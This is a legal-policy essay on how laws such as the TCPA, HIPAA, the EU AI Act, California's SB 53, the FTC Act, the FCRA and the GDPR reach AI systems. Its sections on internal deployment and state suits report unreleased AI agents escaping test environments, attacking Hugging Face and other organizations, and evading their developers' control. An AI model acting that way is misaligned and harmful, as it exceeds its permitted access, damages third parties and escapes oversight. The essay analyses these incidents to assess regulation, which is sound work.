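By the late 1980s telemarketers had machines that dialed numbers at random or in sequence. The machines rang hospital rooms and emergency lines, and could tie up every line in an office that had consecutive numbers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricted calls made without the recipient's consent to cell phones and some other lines if the caller used an "automatic telephone dialing system" or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". These two phrases have aged very differently, and comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing different laws, because they appear in the same sentence and the same agency interprets both.

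The Act defines the dialing system by its ability to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". Companies later switched to dialing from lists of known customers and debtors. From 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied the definition to equipment that dialed from such lists, and in 2015 it also counted what a device could do with added software. A federal appeals court threw out the 2015 ruling in 2018, partly because the ruling would have made every smartphone an automatic dialing system.

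*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) largely ended the broad reading of the Act. Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account, though he had never had one. Facebook's system sent the texts automatically to stored numbers. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that to be covered, a device must use a random or sequential generator either to store numbers or to produce them. Most modern equipment does neither, so the Act no longer covered automatic dialing of stored numbers, which the FCC had treated as covered for eighteen years.

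Florida passed its own law within months, covering automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. A wave of lawsuits followed, and in 2023 the state changed "or" to "and", so the law no longer covered many systems.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act's wording about voices needed much less interpretation. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The next month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act, so callers who use them need consent. The FCC only had to give the word its ordinary meaning, because "artificial" describes the voice, whatever machine produces it. Courts may still disagree, since the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that district courts need not follow the FCC's readings of this statute,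 but a defendant would struggle to argue that a cloned voice is not artificial.

These two triggers would not cover personal text messages that a company has AI write to each customer on a stored list, because the company uses neither a random number generator nor a voice. Separate limits on telemarketing might still apply.

### Health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) was partly meant to move medical billing from paper to computers, and its privacy rules apply to those involved in that billing. They cover health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and providers who send information electronically for transactions such as insurance claims. They also cover contractors for these groups, known as business associates, whom Congress made directly liable in 2009.

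Whether HIPAA covers an AI developer depends on the developer's business relationships, even when the patient, the information and the model are the same. Under HIPAA, a hospital that orders a blood test generally cannot give the result to an advertiser without the patient's permission. If a doctor at the hospital enters the result into an AI model that the hospital has hired a developer to provide, HIPAA covers the developer too, as a business associate. If the patient pastes the same result into a consumer chatbot running on the same model, HIPAA doesn't apply to the developer.

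HIPAA mostly hasn't covered fitness trackers, period-tracking apps and chatbots, because it applies to a list of institutions that is hard to interpret more broadly. In 2022 the health department issued guidance that tried to extend the rules to tracking code on hospitals' public web pages. A federal judge in Texas struck down part of that guidance in 2024, because a visit to such a page doesn't reveal whether the visitor is a patient. Legislatures have filled some of the gap with new laws. In 2009 Congress required companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell customers about breaches, and in 2023 Washington State passed a law protecting consumers' health data held by many kinds of business.

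### Which wording could stretch

The phrases that adapted best, "similar audio visual materials" and "artificial", describe what people receive. The phrase that courts refused to extend describes a mechanism inside a machine, and HIPAA's list names institutions. This is some evidence that drafters of channel triggers should describe a product by what it does for its users. Legislatures now defining "companion chatbot" face the same choice. But four statutes are too few to establish a general rule, and the VPPA also let private plaintiffs claim $2,500, which gave them a strong incentive to look for new defendants. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so nobody had the same incentive to test how far it reaches.

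A flexible term can also be read too broadly. The Video Privacy Protection Act still covers the viewing records that Congress cared about, but a sports site in 2022 could not have worked out from the text whether its newsletter subscribers were "consumers", and the four appeals courts that considered the question split evenly.

### Release as a trigger

Some laws attach when a product reaches the market. That approach suits toys and machines, which cannot hurt the public while they are still in the factory, and the EU AI Act grew out of European product-safety law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of the Act's definitions, gives two events that matter:

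- "Placing on the market" is the first supply of an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.
- "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use, including the developer's own use in the EU.

A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools. Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act's provision on scope as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to developers of a system if they place it on the market or put it into service, but to developers of a general-purpose model only if they place it on the market.

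Release is a convenient trigger because it has a date and a rule tied to it doesn't apply to experiments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that release produces information without any action by the regulator, because users complain, researchers run tests and rivals look for faults.

A developer can use a model for serious work without releasing it to the public. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to 2,000 of its own engineers in February and sells it in August. A rule triggered only by public release would impose no duties for the first seven months, and none at all if the company decided not to sell the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. The internal version can also be riskier. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often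 give their own researchers versions trained to comply with any request, and may let an internal system change the company's code or start new training runs.

### Whether internal use counts in Europe

The Commission treats some internal use as release. Under its *General FAQ*, a model counts as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes code for a developer's commercial chatbot might qualify, while one that only sorts the company's old files probably would not. The Commission's reading isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

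Pistillo reaches the same result by a longer argument. A useful internal model normally needs tools and access to the company's computers, which make it part of a system. A developer that uses that system itself in the EU has put it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer's own model in such a system should count as placed on the market. The developer would then have the duties that come with release, even if no customer had ever used the model.

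This argument faces two objections. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Also, a company whose engineers all work in California may not be using the system "in the Union". Pistillo suggests that staff in a European office, or European use of the system's output, could provide the link to the Union. A broader reading would treat any business use on the EU market as placing on the market, but Pistillo doubts it because it would erase most of the difference between the Act's two events.

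The best argument for coverage is that if the Act applied to internal systems but not to the general-purpose models inside them, it could regulate a company's narrow hiring tool but not the far more capable model that designs its next generation of AI. But an odd result doesn't prove that the legislature intended otherwise. The Court of Justice would have to decide how broadly it could read a term from product-safety law, much as American courts had to with "video tape service provider".

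### The research exemption

Two provisions exempt research from the Act. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model developed specifically for scientific research and development and put into service solely for that purpose. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

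Pistillo reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, because the words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that it applies only to models built for science and used for nothing else. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. The Act would therefore still apply to a model that automates the development of commercial AI. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior would be exempt.

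The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of the substance a year, and it treats scaling up a production process as product development. The requirement for controlled conditions has some appeal for AI, since a model that gets out of its test environment was evidently not well controlled. The comparison works less well for scale, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. EU data-protection law also counts privately funded technological development as scientific research.

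Article 2(8) is the harder obstacle for regulators. Its exemption covers the period before release and isn't limited to science. There is an exception for real-world testing, but Article 3 defines this as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental escape isn't an attempt to gather data, even if the model attacks a real company. On a literal reading, a developer may therefore keep the exemption if its model reaches real servers by mistake, even though it may lose the exemption by deliberately trying out the model on them.

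### The Commission's inquiries

This question became urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three other organizations during testing. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

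The Commission's list of systemic risks covered by the rules, which Fortune (2026) had quoted two days earlier, included loss of control and cyber offense. Everyone therefore accepted that the duties address these kinds of harm, and the dispute was about whether the duties had been triggered.

In September, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported the Commission's view that internal use, such as the two companies' testing, might count as placing a model on the market. The Commission said it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption were as broad as some feared. He argued that the risk arises once the technology exists, whether or not the public has access to it. Risto Uuk of the Future of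 Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act could not be read to create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

Uuk's argument about purpose is strong, but he doesn't identify any wording in the Act that would bring the agent back within its scope. The Commission's theory has a basis in the wording but makes the rule harder to foresee, because a developer would have to predict which of its internal uses the Commission will later consider essential to a product.

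By then the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already volunteered documents, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests about how the companies contain and test their models. Lawyers argued that the research exemption covered such testing.

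Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which might lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

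Under that theory, whether each company broke the law may depend on what it did with the model afterwards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show compliance, requires signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But as Kwon and Casper explain, the code applies only to models that the Act already covers. If a company later sells the model that escaped, the Commission can argue that the company's duties extended back to the tests. Otherwise, the Commission has to base its case on the company's internal use of the model.

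The Commission also asked whether the agents had attacked organizations in the EU. A victim there would make the case more pressing but wouldn't bring the model's developer within Article 2. That article does list "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom the Act applies, but this mainly lets them use the rights the Act gives them. A rule triggered by who is affected would have avoided much of the dispute, because a duty that applied whenever an AI agent broke into a European company's computers would not depend on whether anyone had released the agent.

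Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, was therefore too pessimistic about released models when he told MLex that fines are the AI Office's strongest power and that it cannot keep models off the European market. A recall is of little use, however, if the model was never on sale.

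### Internal use in American frontier laws

The American laws deal with internal use more directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a developer must publish its transparency report when it deploys. Separate provisions then require large frontier developers to manage risks from their own use. Kwon and Casper, describing both laws as of January 2026, list the main ones:

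- The developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The developer must review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- It must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter.

This avoids the European argument over what counts as the market, but it lets the developer partly decide when the rule applies. Neither law defines "extensively". A company might give a model to five researchers in January, to fifty in February and to everyone by April, with no obvious day on which extensive use began. The developer also sets the criteria for when changes to a model require new disclosures, so it could treat each of a hundred small changes as minor even if together they made the model much more capable.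 *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that both laws require companies to follow their own risk plans but set no minimum standard for those plans.

Regulators would also have trouble noticing a violation. The quarterly reports are summaries that leave out the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. New York at least requires large developers to register, so officials know whom to ask. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has no separate duties for internal use. It would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on noncompliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban, and that officials cannot request material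 from a developer they don't know about.

If a large developer's unreleased model broke into another company's servers but injured nobody, in an escape like those of 2026, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in as an incident. SB 53's duties on internal use apply without any release, but its duty to report a "critical safety incident" covers loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and the behavior shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. All these provisions concern frontier models, so they would not cover an escape by a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which seems to describe most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

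## Rules that protect any consumer or any person whose data is used

Laws that protect any consumer, or anyone whose personal data a company uses, offer the strongest evidence for affected-party triggers, and some of them have applied to new technology for more than fifty years. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over that summer's escapes, and its case does not depend on whether anyone had released the models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its first page, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances, and neither has a compute threshold or a definition of AI.

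### How the FTC Act came to protect consumers

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition", a trigger that protected rival businesses. The Commission pursued false advertising on the theory that a dishonest seller takes customers from honest ones. In 1931 the Supreme Court held the Commission to that theory in a case against Raladam, which sold an "obesity cure" containing thyroid extract and advertised it as safe. The Court threw out the Commission's order against the ads because the Commission had not shown that they hurt any competitor.

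In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Commission could now act against the same seller over the same advertisement because of its effect on customers.

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the Commission's test for deception: a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer decides. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was hurt. Under a separate test, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

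If a startup advertises that its chatbot recognizes medical emergencies, but in tests it recognizes only 40 out of 100, the claim is probably deceptive even if no user has yet been harmed. If the startup had made no claim about emergencies, the Commission could argue that the startup left out something important, or try to prove unfairness, which would mean showing a substantial injury and weighing it against the chatbot's benefits. Deception is therefore easiest to prove against companies that promise a lot, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less about safety.

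Section 5 also has some entity triggers. It exempts banks, most nonprofits and common carriers, which include telephone companies. In 2014 the Commission sued AT&T for slowing the connections of customers who had paid for unlimited data. Three appeals judges held in 2016 that all of AT&T was exempt because part of it was a common carrier. That reading might have let an AI company escape Section 5 by buying a telephone network, but in 2018 the full Ninth Circuit reversed the decision and limited the exemption to common-carrier services.

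### From data security to AI

From about 2002 the Commission treated false promises about data security as deceptive, and within a few years it also treated very poor security as unfair, even if the company had promised nothing. Hackers broke into the network of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment-card data on more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity and that the Commission had never told companies what security it required. The Third Circuit rejected both arguments in 2015, reasoning that after the second break-in, at the latest, Wyndham should have known that a court might find its practices unfair.

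The Commission was less successful against LabMD, a small medical laboratory where file-sharing software had exposed a document with data on about 9,300 patients. It ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. The Eleventh Circuit threw the order out in 2018 because it didn't tell the company what to do or stop doing. The court was willing to assume that LabMD's security had been unfair, so the problem was the vagueness of the duty, not the trigger for the rule.

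The existing trigger applied to AI without a new interpretation. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the technology policy group TechFreedom, agrees with the Commission that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, and cites four recent cases about exaggerated claims. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer", IntelliVision said its face recognition was free of racial and gender bias, and Evolv sold weapon scanners to schools. Workado advertised an AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, but the Commission alleged that it was right only 53 percent of the time on general text. In these cases the Commission had to compare a company's claim with its product's performance, and the size of the model was irrelevant.

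The injured consumers don't have to be the company's customers. The website Qchex let users create checks on almost any bank account without properly verifying that the account was theirs. It produced more than $400 million in checks from accounts that it later froze for fraud. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that the operator, Neovi, had acted unfairly toward the people whose accounts the fraudsters used, although most had never heard of the site. A developer could face a similar argument if its model helps criminals steal from people who aren't its customers.

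The Commission tried a related theory in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews. Rytr agreed to an order barring it from offering the feature. In December 2025, after a change of administration, the Commission canceled the order, although neither the statute nor the tool had changed in a way that explained the reversal. The Commission concluded that the complaint had not met the Act's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

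The FTC went further in July 2026, when it published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in response to an executive order from President Trump. The statement argues that a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. Its example is Colorado's AI Act. A company might avoid the problem by telling consumers truthfully what its model is designed to do. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) added that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

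Another law firm's analysis, Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*, points out that this would extend the concept of deception from claims about a product to the design of a model. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, told the Commission that companies do not violate Section 5 by complying with state AI laws. EPIC's argument is stronger than the Commission's where a company discloses what it has changed, since the Commission accepts that disclosure can prevent deception. But the dispute shows that an agency can use a broad consumer law against more specific protections, including those for people affected by AI decisions.

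Congress has sometimes reacted to the breadth of Section 5 by reducing the Commission's power. In 1978 the Commission proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that the Washington Post accused the Commission of becoming a "great national nanny", and that Congress then restricted it. The Commission's remedies are also weak. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not recover consumers' money through its usual route to federal court.

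### The states' suits against OpenAI

Every state has its own consumer-protection law, many of them modeled on Section 5, so enforcement does not depend only on the federal government. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarizes the state's allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. Florida's statute covers unfair or deceptive conduct in "trade or commerce" and names no technology. The statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, according to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General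 lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists that request as undecided.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their complaints, which contain large identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, poor medical and tax advice, and the collection of children's data. They also say OpenAI did not keep public commitments, including a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas.

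None of these claims depends on which model ChatGPT was running. OpenAI has replaced the model many times, and its duties under a frontier law might change each time. A consumer statute applies to the product as people bought and used it. It can cover a small, cheap model as easily as a large one, if the company offered it to consumers.

OpenAI disputes that it neglects safety. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figure that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI also said it wanted policies "that apply to the entire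 AI industry — not just one company."

A drawback of enforcing the law case by case is that each outcome binds only the company involved. In August 2026 Meta settled the states' claims about teenagers on Facebook and Instagram for $18 billion and agreed to new safety measures. As Levy notes, those measures did not apply to the rest of the industry, and Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A judgment against OpenAI would likewise bind only OpenAI, although other developers would study it closely.

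No court has decided whether ChatGPT violated any of these statutes. Iowa has one encouraging precedent. In May 2026, the county court handling its OpenAI case let the state's consumer-fraud suit against the gaming company Roblox proceed, according to the Iowa Attorney General. The ruling allowed the state to try to prove its case but did not find that Roblox had broken the law.

### Using consumer law against an escaped model

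The suits over escaped models would require consumer law to cover more. In August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the attack on Hugging Face might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and told it to preserve its records. Iowa's October suit included a separate count about testing autonomous agents, and California then centered its case on such testing.

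California alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

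The link to consumers is less direct here than in the ChatGPT suits, because Hugging Face did not lose anything by believing an advertisement. California makes the link by alleging that OpenAI misled its users and the public about how securely it tested its models. The state can also argue that the testing itself was unfair, because its law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. But California courts have used at least three tests for "unfair" in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the company's reasons, some consider whether the practice goes against a policy in another law, and some use the same test as the FTC.

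The possible penalty is just as hard to predict. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and courts decide what counts as one. If a court counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted 10 million Californians who had seen a misleading claim about safe testing, the maximum would be $25 billion, though a judge could impose far less. A developer had reason to expect some consumer law might apply to reckless testing, but could not have worked out what precautions the law required or what a failure would cost.

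### Reports about a consumer

When Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970, credit bureaus and investigators kept files on people's debts, jobs and reputations, often on paper, and those people usually could not see them. The Act covers a "consumer report", which is any communication of information about a person's credit, character, reputation or way of life that someone uses, or expects to use, to decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other benefits.

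The definition includes any "written, oral, or other communication", so it covers a neural network's score as well as a typed letter. Under the Act, the company that compiles the report must use reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible, and must investigate any disputed entry. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before ordering a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Congress has amended the Act several times, for instance to deal with identity theft, but did not have to rewrite the basic definition when computers replaced paper files.

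However, a communication is a consumer report only if it comes from a "consumer reporting agency", a business that, for a fee or as a cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide reports to third parties. The affected-party trigger therefore applies only if an entity trigger, which depends on the kind of business that sent the information, is also met.

The retailer that screens job applicants with a small model shows how much depends on this second condition:

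| How the retailer gets its scores | Does the FCRA apply? |
|---|---|
| It builds a model and scores the application forms itself | no, because no outside agency sends a report |
| It buys scores from a firm that combines the forms with data gathered elsewhere | probably |
| It licenses a vendor's software and runs it on its own files | disputed |

In all three cases, an applicant could lose a job because of the same wrong score. *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) is the leading authority on the third. A couple had trouble refinancing their home because Fannie Mae's software, which lenders used to assess loans, wrongly treated an earlier sale as a foreclosure. A divided Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because it had supplied a tool that the lenders themselves used to evaluate borrowers. An AI vendor can make the same argument,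 although it is weaker if the vendor runs the model on its own computers and adds its own information.

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which rates candidates for large employers, arguing that its ratings are consumer reports. They alleged that it gathered information about applicants from outside sources and scored each applicant from 0 to 5. Eightfold replied that it does not scrape social media and that it uses data candidates or employers provide. If Eightfold's account is accurate, its business is closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

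Many data brokers sell profiles of people with a notice that buyers must not use them for hiring or lending. The FTC did not accept such a notice from Spokeo, which had marketed its profiles to recruiters, and Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have treated many more brokers as consumer reporting agencies, partly by covering anyone who sold data on income or credit history. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025 under new leadership.

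The FCRA has therefore held up well for information from a recognizable reporting business, but badly when the same information comes from another source. Removing the agency requirement would close that gap, but the Act would then also cover an employer who phoned a former manager for a reference. Congress needed some limit, and it chose one based on the businesses that existed in 1970.

### Personal data in Europe

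The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). It has no equivalent of the consumer reporting agency, so it can apply to a hospital, a retailer or an AI laboratory. It can also apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It exempts purely household activities and some government work. Under Recital 15, protection should be "technologically neutral" and not depend on the techniques used.

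Regulators could apply the GDPR to ChatGPT without new legislation. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Its objections included the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal information. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then restored it about a month later with more information for users and a way to object to training. By contrast, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations.

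Italy's order, however, protected people's data and would not have addressed a model's other dangers. A biology model trained only on viral genomes might use no personal data, so the GDPR might not restrict its developer, no matter how dangerous the model was.

It is also hard to say whether the definition of personal data covers trained models. No parameter in a model is obviously someone's address, yet the model can sometimes reproduce an address from its training data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not itself store personal data, although its inputs and outputs may contain some. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view in December 2024. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, by direct extraction or through ordinary questions,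 is insignificant.

A company that downloads a model and only keeps a copy is not processing personal data in Hamburg's view, but it may be in the Board's. If it is, people may have a right to have the information about them in the model corrected or erased. Erasing information from a model can be harder than deleting a row from a database, because the information may be spread over many parameters. The surest method is to retrain the model without it. Developers can filter a model's output, but this doesn't change the parameters.

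Pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names, raises a similar problem. The EU's Court of Justice decided a case about such data, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. The Board sent some comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, labeled with codes that only the Board could match to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU agencies, found that the Board should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

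The Court held that an opinion is personal data about the person who expresses it, since it conveys that person's thinking. It also held that coded data can be personal data for the sender but anonymous for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the data is collected, so it depends on whether the Board could identify those people, which it could.

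If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends their records to an AI developer, the records are still personal data for the hospital, which keeps the key. Whether they are personal data for the developer depends on what else they contain and what the developer can do with them. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a postal code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. If the records include those details, the developer may be able to identify patients by matching the records with a public list. Better AI tools will make such matching easier, so a trigger based on the people affected also depends on technology. Data that was anonymous for a company in 2026 may be personal data for it in 2030, even if nobody has altered the file.

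In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the Court's approach to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the Supervisor urged legislators to reject the change, saying it went beyond the Court's rulings and would narrow the concept of personal data. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 and needs approval from both the European Parliament and the member governments.

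Companies fairly complain that the present definition is hard to apply. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that as sensors and data analysis spread, almost any information could come to relate to an identifiable person, and the GDPR would become "the law of everything". But a definition based only on each holder's own ability to identify people would give companies a reason to split work among several firms, none of which could identify anyone alone.

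### "People, not places"

American constitutional law changed its trigger from physical intrusion to people in 1967, and courts are still working out what the change means. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had tapped the telephones of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, from wires outside his property. The Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that this was not a search, because the agents had not entered his house or taken any object.

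This trigger was clear but produced strange distinctions between cases in which people had lost the same privacy. In 1942 the Court allowed agents to listen through an office wall with a device placed against it. In 1961 it held that police had conducted a search when they pushed a "spike mike" through a wall until it touched a heating duct.

The Supreme Court abandoned *Olmstead*'s approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth that Charles Katz used to place bets. The government argued that the agents had never entered the booth. The Court replied that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and held that the agents had needed a warrant. *Olmstead* had stood for 39 years, although Congress had restricted wiretapping by statute in 1934.

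The phrase identifies whom the Amendment protects but not what it protects them from. Later courts therefore used a test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion in *Katz*, under which a person must have actually expected privacy and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. In 1979 the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they reveal them to the telephone company. Applied mechanically, that reasoning would leave almost everything people do online unprotected, because a company handles nearly all of it.

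The Court limited its earlier rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI had obtained records from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies without a warrant. The records showed 12,898 locations for his phone over 127 days, about 100 a day. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that obtaining them was a search, even though the companies held the records. It stressed that such records reveal a great deal and that people can hardly avoid creating them.

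Some Supreme Court justices have called the *Katz* test unstable. Justice Scalia wrote in 1998 that the expectations society accepts as reasonable bear "an uncanny resemblance" to those that the justices consider reasonable. In *Carpenter*, Justice Thomas argued that the test has no basis in the Constitution's text, and Justice Gorsuch found its results unpredictable. The test can also be circular, since a government might destroy the expectation that protects callers by announcing that it was listening to every call. The protection can also weaken as a technology spreads. The Court held in 2001 that police needed a warrant to scan a house with a heat sensor, partly because such sensors were "not in general public use", so the same scan might need no warrant once many people own one.

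*Katz* has still covered intrusions that *Olmstead* would not have, including one that depended on commercial cell-phone networks, which did not exist when *Katz* was decided in 1967. But under *Katz*, police and companies know less in advance about what counts as a search. For example, *Carpenter* held that obtaining seven days of location records is a search, but expressly left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

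## Rules that attach when AI is used on a person

The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects people when somebody decides whether to lend to them or hire them, but only if the information used came from a particular kind of business. Some newer laws apply when someone uses software to help decide something important about a person, regardless of who supplied the software or the information. Colorado passed one such law and replaced it with another without ever enforcing the first.

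### Two versions of one trigger

The first law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. To be a substantial factor, a system's output only had to assist in the decision and be able to change the result. The law was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which is unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected trait.

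Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome. Both laws call a company that uses the technology a deployer.

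| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs | anything that computes an output from personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual |
| Link to the decision | assists, and could alter the outcome | more than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome |
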